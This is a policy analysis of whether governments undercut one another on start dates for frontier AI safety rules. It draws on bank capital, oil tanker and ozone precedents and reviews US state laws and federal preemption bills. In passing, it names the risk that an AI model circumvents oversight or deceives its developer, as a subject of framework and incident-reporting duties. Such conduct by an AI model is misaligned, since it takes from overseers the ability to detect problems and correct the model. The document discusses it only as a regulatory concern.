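Developers' own frameworks often require less for internal use. Once a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, Google's framework requires safeguards against misuse only for external deployment, although its recommendations for protecting the weights still apply. For models that could speed up AI research, it also requires safeguards for high-risk internal uses, such as automating that research. OpenAI's framework covers internal models only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model circumvents oversight.

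Some of this difference is reasonable. A company knows its employees and can watch what they do, so the risk that someone will use a model to make a weapon is lower among employees than among millions of customers. Loss of control and theft are different, because a model can deceive its developer, or a thief can copy it, before anyone outside the company has used it. xAI's June 2026 framework is broader on paper, because it makes acceptable risk a condition for developing and using a model as well as for selling it.

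A developer gives up sales while it keeps a model to itself. If a model would earn $500 million a month, delaying its release for six months to avoid a pre-release report would cost $3 billion in lost or postponed revenue. But a company that used the model to build the next one faster might gain more from secrecy than from sales, and an early start date for release duties would then strengthen its existing incentive to withhold the model. The American states' requirement for summaries of internal-use risk helps because it still applies when a developer keeps the model in-house.

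Outsiders can see when a developer launches late in Paris or moves its headquarters to Texas, but they usually learn about an internal model only when its developer announces it. The lack of a documented case is therefore weaker evidence about internal models than about relocation.

### Lobbying over dates

On 3 July 2025, more than 40 European business leaders, including the heads of Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, published an open letter asking the Commission to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years. They wanted the pause to cover the rules on high-risk systems as well as the duties on general-purpose models that were due to start a month later. They argued that the rules were unclear and overlapping, and that companies needed time to implement them.

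Most of the signatories ran companies that use AI or supply the industry, and only a few, such as Mistral, developed large models. The high-risk rules could require a manufacturer to change many products, so it had more to gain from a delay than a developer with one framework to write. Later in July, Mistral agreed to sign the code of practice, even though it had asked for a delay.

The largest American developers have often lobbied for a single set of rules instead of a later start date. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Newsom proposing that California treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed the EU code or agreed to work with the federal government's testing centre. The proposal would have replaced a separate Californian duty with commitments OpenAI had already made, so the state's start date would have mattered little to the company.

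Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company preferred federal rules but argued that AI would advance before Washington agreed on them. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for New York's RAISE Act when the governor signed it in December, but continued to call for federal legislation. MLex reported that they also backed California's two laws on AI auditors in 2026.

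Companies may support a law because they believe in it, but these laws also added little burden for those that already published frameworks. CSIS finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Anthropic gave both safety and commercial reasons for supporting SB 53, arguing that it would stop developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition intensified. Such a rule benefits a careful developer because its competitors must also keep spending on precautions.

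A company's official endorsements do not show everything its people lobby for. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposes what it sees as excessive state regulation of AI. In November 2025, the group chose Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, as its first target. A legislator considering an early start date might reasonably worry more about that campaign than about a developer moving away.

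## What happened when governments set different schedules before?

The European Union has twice postponed a set of bank capital rules because the United States had not adopted its own version. This delay is the closest precedent for one government's delay leading to another's. By contrast, the United States set an early deadline for oil tankers alone, and the rest of the world later tightened its own. For ozone-depleting chemicals, governments agreed on a fast and a slow schedule in the same treaty.

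### Bank capital: delay answering delay

Banks must hold capital, mainly shareholders' money, to absorb losses. The 2008 financial crisis showed that many held too little against losses on the shares, bonds and derivatives they traded. The Basel Committee responded with the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, a set of standards it adopted in 2016 and revised in 2019. A bank can calculate its capital requirement with a standard formula or, if its supervisor agrees, with its own internal models, which typically produce a lower figure.

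Basel standards are not binding in a country until it writes them into its own law. Canada and Japan had done so by mid-2024, but the United States had not.

| Announced | Who | New date | Official reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Basel Committee | 1 January 2023, from 2022 | Covid-19 |
| 24 July 2024 | EU | 1 January 2026, from 2025 | Align with other major jurisdictions and keep a level playing field |
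| 17 January 2025 | UK, all remaining Basel rules | 1 January 2027, from 2026 | Uncertainty about other countries' dates; competitiveness and growth |
| 12 June 2025 | EU | 1 January 2027 | Further delays abroad |
| 15 July 2025 | UK, internal models only | 1 January 2028 | Continued uncertainty about other countries' dates |
| 4 June 2026 | EU | Applies in 2027, with relief until the end of 2029 | Uncertainty and divergence abroad, particularly in the US |

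EU legislators had expected this problem. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) explains that the EU's 2024 banking law let the Commission postpone the trading rules by up to two years, or soften them for up to three, if other countries departed significantly from the standards. The justification was that banks can easily sell trading services across borders. The Commission used this power in July 2024, the month the law entered into force.

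A year later, the European Commission used the power again to postpone the market risk rules. *Commission proposes to postpone by one additional year the market risk prudential* (2025) quotes the financial services commissioner, Maria Luís Albuquerque, insisting that "the EU shall not participate in a race-to-the-bottom", and calls a further delay necessary because other major jurisdictions were late.

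That used up the two years. The European Commission then let the rules start in January 2027 but cancelled much of their effect, as its *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* describes. A bank whose capital requirement would rise can apply a multiplier that offsets the increase. If a bank needed €1 billion of capital under the old rules and €1.25 billion under the new ones, a multiplier of 0.8 would bring it back to €1 billion. Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* treated this as a three-year delay. For a bank that uses the multiplier throughout, the full requirement would arrive five years after the date in the 2024 law. Parliament and the Council had three months to object, which could be extended by another three.

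The two-year limit prevented the Commission from moving the date again, but the Commission still weakened the content of the rules.

The UK had already moved its date from January 2025 to January 2026 in two steps while it was writing the rules. The Prudential Regulation Authority is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. Its *PS1/26* (2026), which contains the final rules, attributes the next delay to both uncertainty abroad and concerns about competitiveness and growth. The authority then gave internal models another year. IFR (2025) reported that the authority wanted to coordinate rules for cross-border trading after the American delay. Regulation Tomorrow's *The Capital Requirements Regulation (Market Risk Transitional Provision) Regulations 2026* (2026) gives a more practical reason, which is that British institutions might face extra operational burdens and complexity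 if the UK went first. A regulator with that concern may want a common date without wanting a weaker rule.

The content of the rules has started to converge too. One test in the Basel standards checks whether a trading desk's model tracks its actual profits and losses, and a desk that fails must use the standard formula. The EU has suspended the test's effect on capital for three years because other jurisdictions had made it non-binding, at least temporarily. In June 2026 the Prudential Regulation Authority proposed extending its own monitoring period for the test from one year to three. Both changes also had technical reasons. The European Commission notes that desks had trouble passing the test, and that failing it did not necessarily mean a model was flawed.

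At the beginning of December 2026 the American rules were still not final. Regulators' 2023 draft would have raised big banks' capital requirements by up to 20%, but their March 2026 proposal would cut them by about 5% (Portfolio, *Lazít a Fed*, 2026). These figures cover the whole capital package, not just trading. The new proposal also had no compliance deadline, and Bautzer and Wilkes (*One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, 2026) warned that banks' risk teams would struggle to get resources without one. In November the Federal Reserve asked a court to dismiss a lawsuit over the rules, arguing that they were still pending (Perera, *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*, 2026). Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026).

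Other governments may now follow the United States on the substance of the rules. Wilkes (2026), in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*, reports that the Commission wants lasting changes to keep a level playing field with American banks. A&O Shearman's *EBA no-action letter and technical considerations to support implementation* (2026) puts the legislative proposal in the first quarter of 2027. Wood (2026), in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*, found that Canada's BMO and Switzerland's UBS, which already follow the new standards, hoped for relief and thought regulators could still adopt the softer American approach.

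These delays had some features of a race to the bottom. Trading business can move between countries, and governments said openly that they were reacting to one another's dates. The EU applied the rest of the Basel package on time in January 2025 and delayed only the part where it considered international competition most intense. The theory of regulatory competition predicts this kind of selective delay, although the UK delayed the whole package.

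Two things count against calling it a full race. First, the official reasons are weaker evidence than they look, at least in the EU. The law allowed the Commission to postpone only for the sake of the level playing field, so it would have had to give that reason even if it mainly wanted to please European banks. Second, American regulators don't seem to have been responding to Europe. Portfolio describes heavy lobbying by American banks to soften the 2023 draft. The EU and UK reacted to a US delay caused by domestic politics.

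It's also unclear whether a binding agreement on dates would have helped. The Commission says it supports the Basel standards, so the EU might have welcomed such an agreement. But American regulators proposed lower capital requirements in 2026, which suggests they may not have wanted the original rules on any date.

The main lesson for AI is that a clause like the EU's, which gives a power to postpone whenever others are late, lets one country's delay spread to others without a new vote on the underlying law. The pressure to use such a clause should be weaker for AI safety frameworks than for bank capital rules, because a bank must fund extra capital for as long as it keeps trading. A bank's overall capital requirement also comes mainly from its home country, so an American bank can compete for European clients under American rules, which an American AI developer cannot do.

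### Oil tankers: an early rule that spread

In March 1989 the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 37,000 tonnes of oil. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which required new tankers trading to the United States to have double hulls. A double hull puts a second layer of steel around the cargo, so a minor collision or grounding may tear the outer layer without releasing oil. The act also set dates for retiring existing single-hull ships from American waters, starting in 1995.

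The United States did this alone. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a slower schedule in 1992 and shortened it twice.

| Schedule | Adopted | When single-hull tankers had to stop |
|---|---|---|
| United States | August 1990 | From 1995 to 2010, by age and size; 2015 for some ships, such as those with double bottoms |
| IMO, first version | March 1992 | At 25 or 30 years old, so about 2026 for the newest |
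| IMO, after the *Erika* | April 2001 | 2007 for the oldest designs, 2015 for the rest |
| EU, after the *Prestige* | July 2003 | 2005 for the oldest designs, 2010 for the rest |
| IMO, after the *Prestige* | December 2003 | As in the EU, but a ship's flag state could allow some to continue until 2015 |

The American rule covered any tanker that called at an American port, whatever flag it flew, and the United States was the world's largest oil importer. Owners cannot remove a ship's second hull between voyages, so anyone ordering a tanker that might carry oil to America during the next 25 years had a strong reason to order a double hull. The IMO's requirement for new ships soon followed, covering those ordered from July 1993, three years after the American cut-off.

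Owners of existing ships, however, could send them elsewhere. Under the first two schedules, a single-hull tanker that had become too old for American ports could still carry oil to Europe for years. In December 1999 the *Erika*, a 24-year-old single-hull tanker, broke up off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of oil. A few months later the European Commission warned that single-hull ships banned from American waters would increasingly operate in Europe, and proposed phase-out dates similar to the American ones. The IMO shortened its schedule the following year.

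The slower schedule attracted business that Europe didn't want. An old tanker brings little tax revenue or employment to the country whose coast it passes, and an accident can cost that country a great deal. A government with a later deadline therefore has a reason to bring it forward. That reason may be weaker for AI, because a data centre offers its host much more.

In November 2002 the *Prestige*, a 26-year-old tanker, sank off north-western Spain after spilling oil for days. The next summer the EU brought forward its phase-out dates and banned single-hull tankers carrying heavy oil from its ports, without waiting for the IMO. The IMO adopted much the same dates in December 2003. It let flag states grant some ships extra years, but port states could still turn those ships away. Owners therefore gained little from registering a ship in a lenient country if it needed to enter strict ports.

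It's hard to say how much of this was due to market access. Every major tightening followed a large spill, so public anger provided much of the motive. Market access let the United States, and later the EU, act without waiting for everyone else. Their threat to act alone probably also helped persuade the IMO, since shipowners would rather face one schedule than several.

Port rules also don't cover ships that pass a country without calling at its ports. The *Prestige* had loaded fuel oil in the Baltic and was only passing Spain on its way to Singapore, so even a strict Spanish port rule would not have kept it away from the coast.

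### The Montreal Protocol: two schedules and one destination

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then used in refrigerators and aerosols. It gave developing countries more time because rich countries had caused most of the damage and poorer ones were only beginning to buy refrigerators. Article 5 let a developing country delay its cuts by ten years if it consumed less than 0.3 kg of the main substances per person each year.

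Governments first agreed only to halve CFC use. In 1990 they agreed to end it by 2000 in rich countries and by 2010 in developing ones. In 1992 the rich countries moved their own deadline up to the start of 1996 but left the developing countries' deadline at 2010, so the gap grew from ten years to fourteen. In the meantime, developing countries had to freeze consumption in 1999, halve it by 2005 and cut it by 85% by 2007.

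The per-person limit restricted CFC use during the grace period but still allowed large countries to consume a lot. A country of 50 million people could consume up to 15,000 tonnes a year. China, with about 1.1 billion, could have consumed 330,000 tonnes, close to a third of world CFC production in 1986. A treaty without China and India could therefore have failed even if every other country complied.

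Trade restrictions gave countries a reason to join the Montreal Protocol. Members had to stop importing the controlled substances from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later had to stop exporting to them. They also restricted imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. Manufacturers therefore could not supply members from a country that stayed out, and that country would have trouble buying CFCs itself. Non-members that could show they met the treaty's limits were exempt.

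The third part was the Multilateral Fund, which members created in 1990. Through it, rich countries pay the extra costs that developing countries incur by switching to other chemicals. The first budget was $160 million over three years, to rise to $240 million if China and India joined, which both did. In 1999 the fund agreed to pay $150 million to close China's CFC production and $82 million to close India's.

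Some production did shift to developing countries, where output grew into the 1990s while factories in rich countries closed. By the end of the decade, developing countries made most of the remaining CFCs. But world production still fell by more than four-fifths between 1986 and the late 1990s, so the growth replaced only a small part of what rich countries had stopped making. The treaty also allowed manufacturers in rich countries to make a limited extra amount for developing countries, which reduced the need to build new factories there.

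Smuggling was a more serious leak. CFCs were still legal and cheap in some places after they had become scarce in others, where old refrigerators and car air conditioners still needed them. Estimates of the illegal trade in the mid-1990s commonly run into tens of thousands of tonnes a year worldwide. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, put it at 7,000 to 14,000 tonnes a year in the mid-2000s. These figures are all rough because smuggled imports go unrecorded.

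The slower schedule was only partly to blame for the smuggling. Much of the early illegal supply came from Russia, which had no grace period and kept producing after its 1996 deadline. A heavy American tax on CFCs widened the price gap, and smugglers passed off new chemicals as recycled ones, which remained legal to trade. In 1997, members adopted a licensing system for imports and exports. Along with stricter customs checks, it dealt with these problems more directly than a common deadline would have.

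Cheating continued after the two schedules met in 2010. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al., 2018) found that emissions of one major CFC had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year after 2012. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) traced much of the rise to eastern China. Scientists could detect the breach because the gas mixes into the atmosphere, where monitoring stations pick it up, whereas a developer that secretly trains an AI model leaves no such trace.

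Governments on the faster schedule had much less to fear from the slower one under the protocol than under the bank rules. Everyone knew when the slower schedule would end, countries had to meet intermediate targets, and a country that refused both schedules lost access to trade. European bank regulators had none of these assurances from the United States, which had not set a date for applying the bank rules.

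### What the statistics can show

Three cases cannot show how often governments undercut one another. Researchers have tried to measure this across many governments over many years. American states suit this research because they enforce the same federal environmental laws with varying effort.

David Konisky (2007), a political scientist, studied them in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*. He used yearly data from 1985 to 2000 on how actively states enforced three federal laws, covering air pollution, water pollution and hazardous waste. He then estimated whether a state's enforcement changed with that of the states it competed with for investment, after allowing for other influences. In simplified form, the model is

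*E* = *ρ* × *C* + other influences,

where *E* is the state's enforcement effort, *C* is the average effort of its competitors and *ρ* measures how strongly it reacts. If *ρ* is 0.3 and competitors cut their inspection rate by 10 percentage points, the state cuts its own by 3. If competitors raise theirs by 10 points, it raises its own by 3.

A positive *ρ* therefore fits a race to the top just as well as a race to the bottom. Konisky's more demanding test allowed a state to react differently to stricter and laxer competitors. In a race to the bottom, a state would follow laxer competitors, because it fears losing business to them, and ignore stricter ones, which pose no threat. Konisky found clear evidence that states reacted to their competitors, but not this one-sided pattern.

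Reactions can also die out instead of building into a race. Suppose each of two states has a *ρ* of 0.3, and one cuts inspections by 10 points because of a budget crisis. The other responds by cutting 3 points, the first then cuts another 0.9, and so on, until they are about 11 and 3.3 points below where they began. Enforcement in both states stays well above zero. The decline would continue only if each reaction were at least as large as the change that caused it.

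It is also hard to tell whether governments are reacting to each other or to a shared cause. If a recession hits a whole region, neighbouring states may all cut inspections at once without looking at each other. The EU and the UK both announced delays to their bank rules in 2025, mainly in response to the United States, but a researcher who had only the dates might conclude that one was copying the other. Economists try to deal with this by using influences that affect only the competitors' enforcement, such as conditions in those states, but they can rarely be certain that those conditions don't also affect enforcement in the state being studied.

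Governments may also copy one another for good reasons. A state might reduce inspections because its neighbour found that most of them revealed no problems, or a country might adopt its neighbour's start date to save companies from preparing twice. Enforcement data alone cannot show why governments relaxed their rules, or whether they would have kept stricter ones if the others had agreed to do the same.

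In *Regulatory Races*, Bruce Carruthers and Naomi Lamoreaux (2016) reviewed the wider literature, including work on environmental rules, labour standards, company law and finance. They found that races to the bottom are much less common than the theory might suggest. Regulation often costs a firm little compared with wages, transport or access to customers, so a lighter rule may not be enough to make it move. Domestic voters and firms that benefit from a strict rule can also defend it, even when competitors elsewhere have a weaker one.

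Their conclusion is evidence against a general race over AI start dates, but it may not apply to every AI duty. Much of the research concerns factories, which are harder to move than training runs, and it examines lasting differences in how strict rules are rather than temporary delays. Konisky's data likewise measure how actively states enforced duties already in effect, not when new ones began.

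## Are governments undercutting one another on frontier AI?

It would be evidence of a race to the bottom if a government weakened or delayed a frontier AI rule because a rival's rule was weaker or took effect later. The reason for such a change is harder to establish than the change itself. A government may also weaken or delay a rule because its own companies or a higher level of government press it to, because the standards it relies on are not ready, or because it wants to spare firms a second set of rules by copying a neighbour's.

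By December 2026, several governments had weakened or delayed AI rules. Competition with a rival's rules seems to be a leading explanation only in the United Kingdom, where the evidence for it is weak.

| Case | What happened | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2024–25 | Vetoed a strict bill, then enacted a milder one | Industry pressure, perhaps with some fear of losing developers |
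| New York, 2025–26 | Weakened and postponed the RAISE Act | Imitation of California, under industry pressure |
| Colorado, 2025–26 (not a frontier law) | Postponed its AI Act, then replaced it | Political and legal pressure |
| Utah, 2026 | Frontier bill failed | Pressure from the White House |
| United Kingdom, since 2024 | Promised bill never appeared | Competition for AI companies and alignment with Washington |
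| EU high-risk rules, 2026 (not frontier rules) | Postponed | Unready standards |
| EU general-purpose model duties | Kept their dates | No weakening to explain |
| Illinois, 2026 | Copied the other states and added audits | Imitation, then strengthening |

### How California and New York came to share a template

California's first attempt at a frontier law, SB 1047, went much further than SB 53. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and it would also have imposed duties on companies that rented out computing power. Experts told CSIS that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

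Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. He also noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so he may have worried about losing some of them. But no other state had a frontier AI rule at the time, so he was not responding to another state relaxing one.

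Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, introduced SB 53 in 2025 as a narrower bill on whistleblowers and public computing resources. That July he added the publication duties and independent audits. The final text omits the audits and a provision allowing the attorney general to propose extending the law to smaller developers.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had settled its own law. That version would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final text of March 2026 dropped the ban and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

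New York also replaced a test based on training cost with California's revenue test, and dropped a provision on distilled models, which are smaller models trained on the output of larger ones. The initial bill also included independent audits and whistleblower protection. CSIS reports that legislators removed the audit requirement after it met fierce opposition.

New York made some parts of its law stricter by copying California's. It lowered the threshold for catastrophic harm from 100 deaths to 50 and added loss of control to the list of risks. New York also kept its shorter deadline for incident reports and gave a state office the power to add rules.

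New York moved most of the way down from its stricter position to California's level, as we would expect in a race to the bottom, but the motive fits that explanation less well. Governor Kathy Hochul presented the law as building on California's framework and giving the leading technology states a common benchmark. Both laws bind developers that serve users in the state, so New York could not draw a developer away from California by offering lighter duties or a later start date. California did not weaken its own law in response, and the next state to legislate went further than either.

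### Pressure from Washington

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the money left over from a federal broadband programme after networks are built.

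An executive order cannot repeal a state law, as Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, argued within days of the order. To stop one, the administration has to persuade a court, withhold money from the state or find an agency with the authority to override it. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sought comment on a statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to override state law.

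Colorado's 2024 AI Act was the first broad target. It covered automated decisions in areas such as hiring, lending and housing, whatever the size of the model, so it was not a frontier law. The legislature postponed the act from February to June 2026 after failing to agree on changes. xAI and the Justice Department both sued. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the replacement removed important safety and testing requirements.

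Pressure explains the timing of Colorado's retreat better than competition does, though Governor Polis had wanted changes from the start. When he signed the original act in 2024, he worried about its effect on Colorado's technology industry and about a patchwork of state laws. A governor who fears that his state will be the only one with a rule is in a sense responding to other states, even if they have done nothing.

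Utah is a clearer case, and it did involve a frontier bill, HB 286, which used much the same computing and revenue thresholds as the other states' laws. The bill would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and, for popular chatbots that children were likely to use, a child protection plan. Developers would also have had to report incidents within 15 days, and whistleblowers could have sued.

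The bill cleared a House committee with no votes against it. On 12 February 2026, the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it categorically opposed the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill then died in the Senate. Four months later, its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, won a primary against a sitting senator with 69.5% of the vote. Fiefia plans to reintroduce the bill in the coming session, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

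Federal pressure did not work everywhere. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the executive order, and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 the following July. The pressure seems to have had the most influence where state leaders belonged to the president's party or already had doubts about the rule. Some of its influence may be hidden, though, because a legislator who decides not to introduce a bill leaves no record.

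### Britain's missing bill

The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models, and the new government repeated the plan that July. It has not introduced a frontier AI bill. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration and feared regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies.

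If the report is right, a government postponed a frontier rule partly because a larger rival had turned against such rules, which is the closest match to a race to the bottom. But the account relies on unnamed sources, and a government seeking good relations with Washington might have delayed for diplomatic reasons even if no company had threatened to go elsewhere. Ministers later wanted to deal with AI and copyright in the same bill, which made it harder to write.

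Britain probably gained little business from waiting, since its developers still face American and European rules when they sell there.

### Where rules grew stricter

Illinois took the text that California and New York shared and added the audits that both had dropped. It did so after the executive order and the failure of Utah's bill, which a state in a race to the bottom could have used as excuses to require less.

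It is unclear how much the audits add. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, praises their design but expects a race to the bottom among auditors. Developers choose and pay their auditors, so more lenient auditors will win more clients. The act gives no state agency explicit power to write detailed rules that could prevent this. Illinois bans fees that depend on an audit's result, but auditors still have a reason to be lenient if they want to be hired again the next year.

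Other states have considered similar laws. Massachusetts S. 2630 follows California closely and leaves outside evaluation optional. Michigan H.B. 4668 would require outside evaluation. It would also cover cheaper models, with more than $5 million in computing costs, if the developer had spent over $100 million in the past year. But the Michigan bill lets developers decide whether and how to report incidents, and CSIS thinks it may lose its audit requirement before it passes. Virginia legislators first proposed a licensing system for private verifiers but enacted only a study of one, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

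By December 2026, no state that had enacted a frontier safety law had repealed it, and the newest of the three laws was in most respects the strictest. These facts are more informative than a count of weakened drafts. Lawmakers often weaken bills before passing them, even when they are not competing with another state, so by that measure there would be a "race" almost everywhere.

CSIS attributes the similarity of these laws to shared people and ideas. The threshold of 10^26 operations came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then led part of the work on the EU's code of practice. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, helped lead another part and co-wrote the report Newsom commissioned. State legislators coordinated their bills, and the same companies commented on all of them. With so many people in common, governments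 could easily adopt similar rules without competing for business.

The EU also kept the dates for its general-purpose model duties when it postponed its high-risk rules. This supports the explanation that it postponed those rules because they lacked standards. If the main reason had been fear of American competition, the duties on frontier developers would have been an obvious candidate for delay too.

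### How Congress has tried to replace state laws

The largest threat to state schedules is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Congress has considered several versions.

| Date | Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Moratorium in a budget bill | Blocked most of them for ten years | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| 4 June 2026 | Great American AI Act, a discussion draft | Blocked laws on model development for three years | Sponsors moved its frontier rules to a separate bill |
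| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Bars "new substantive obligations" in three areas, with no end date | Pending in committee |
| September 2026 | Senate negotiations | Would override state laws, details unknown | No published text |
| 19 November 2026 | Revised FRONTIER Act, in summary | Displaces only weaker state laws | No published text |

The moratorium would have covered almost any state rule that restricted AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, and it included no federal safety duties to replace them. Its supporters shortened it to five years to seek a compromise, but the Senate struck the whole provision on 1 July 2025.

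Republican Jay Obernolte, who had supported the moratorium, then spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts eventually agreed. Bullock reports that she was moved by the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. Their June 2026 draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models and offered federal frameworks, incident reports and licensed verifiers in exchange. Trahan's office said in a document that the draft would "federalize" the three states' frontier laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

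The draft pleased few people. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies. On the other side, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze, which they expected technology companies to use in court against all kinds of state measures. Bullock shares some of this concern, since no existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have to work out what it means. He calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thinks it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the preemption.

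The FRONTIER Act addresses several of these complaints. It limits preemption to transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate companies that use AI and enforce general laws. Whistleblower protection is not among the preempted subjects, so California's and Illinois's protections would probably survive.

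Some federal duties also became stricter between June and July. The June draft gave developers 15 days to report an incident, as California does, and did not count a model's deception of its developer as an incident. The July bill requires reports within 72 hours and counts such deception, as New York and Illinois do. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which none of the state laws allows. Competition between federal and state proposals seems to have raised these standards.

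But the July bill dropped the three-year limit on preemption, and its wording is ambiguous. States may not "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers. "New" could mean created after the federal act passes, which would leave existing state laws in force, or it could mean anything beyond what the federal act requires. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says the clause is aimed at statutes such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, so the sponsors apparently meant it to cover existing laws.

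On that reading, the dates would create a gap if Congress had passed the July text and it became law on 1 January 2027. The preemption clause in the version from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) has no start date of its own, so it would presumably apply at once. California's framework duty would lapse after a year in operation, and New York's on its first day. The federal framework duty would not begin until 1 January 2028, so for all of 2027 no American law would require a large developer to have a framework.

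The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes frontier AI auditing, raised this problem in a statement on the bill. In the version carried by Capitol Releases, the institute calls the bill the strongest federal proposal to date but asks Congress not to preempt state laws until their federal replacements are ready. Congress could do this by adding one sentence that keeps each state duty in force until the matching federal duty applies.

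The bill's prospects then changed when Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would let state laws stand where they are more protective, and would require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

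*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes negotiations over a separate Senate bill among Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The bill would require developers to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of some unsafe models, and override state laws. The talks took place before the election, so the terms may change.

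Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 must be reintroduced in the next one. Keith reports that, at a debate on 1 December, Butler did not expect a new AI law within a year and Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive one. The dates set in state laws will therefore probably apply during 2027.

### Ceilings, floors and start dates

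A federal ceiling would prevent states from requiring more than federal law does, while a federal floor would let them require more but override weaker state rules. Either would stop states from undercutting one another below the federal level, but the two have very different effects on timing.

Suppose federal audits begin on 1 January 2028, and a state wants them six months earlier because of a serious incident. A federal floor would allow the earlier date, but a federal ceiling would not. If Congress postponed the federal date to 2030, Illinois's audits would still begin in 2028 under a floor. Under a ceiling, the postponement would apply to every developer in the country, so companies that wanted more time would have to persuade only Congress.

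A temporary ceiling can also delay new duties beyond its stated period. If a three-year freeze began on 1 January 2027, a state could not adopt a new development rule until 2030. If the state then allowed eighteen months of lead time, as Illinois did for its audits, the new duty would begin in mid-2031 at the earliest. Fiefia objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

A floor is hard to write because someone has to decide which law is more protective. The July bill and Illinois's law define a large developer differently, so each is stricter for some firms. Utah's failed bill would have raised a similar problem. Its 15-day deadline for incident reports was weaker than the federal 72-hour deadline, but it would have let whistleblowers sue, which the July bill does not.

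It would be better for courts to compare state and federal laws duty by duty and apply the stricter duty to each developer. Comparing whole laws would be simpler, but it might override a strict provision because the rest of the law was weak. Congress should also say that an earlier start date counts as more protective. Otherwise, a developer could argue that a state duty identical to the federal one, but starting a year earlier, adds no protection and can't take effect until the federal one does.

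### One national standard?

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, wants a single national standard. Its economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue the economist expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on the association's assumptions about adoption and productivity.

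It also covers state AI laws in general. The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, but California and New York were the only states to enact frontier safety laws that year. The saving comes mostly from businesses adopting AI faster, so it is weak evidence of the cost of requiring a few developers to publish frameworks.

CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argues that states may define AI products differently or make conflicting demands, as when one law requires companies to verify users' ages and another restricts the information they need to do it. Small firms may then leave a state because they cannot afford to comply. This concern is reasonable for chatbot and online safety laws, but it applies much less to the three frontier laws, which share most of their definitions and fall mainly on large companies.

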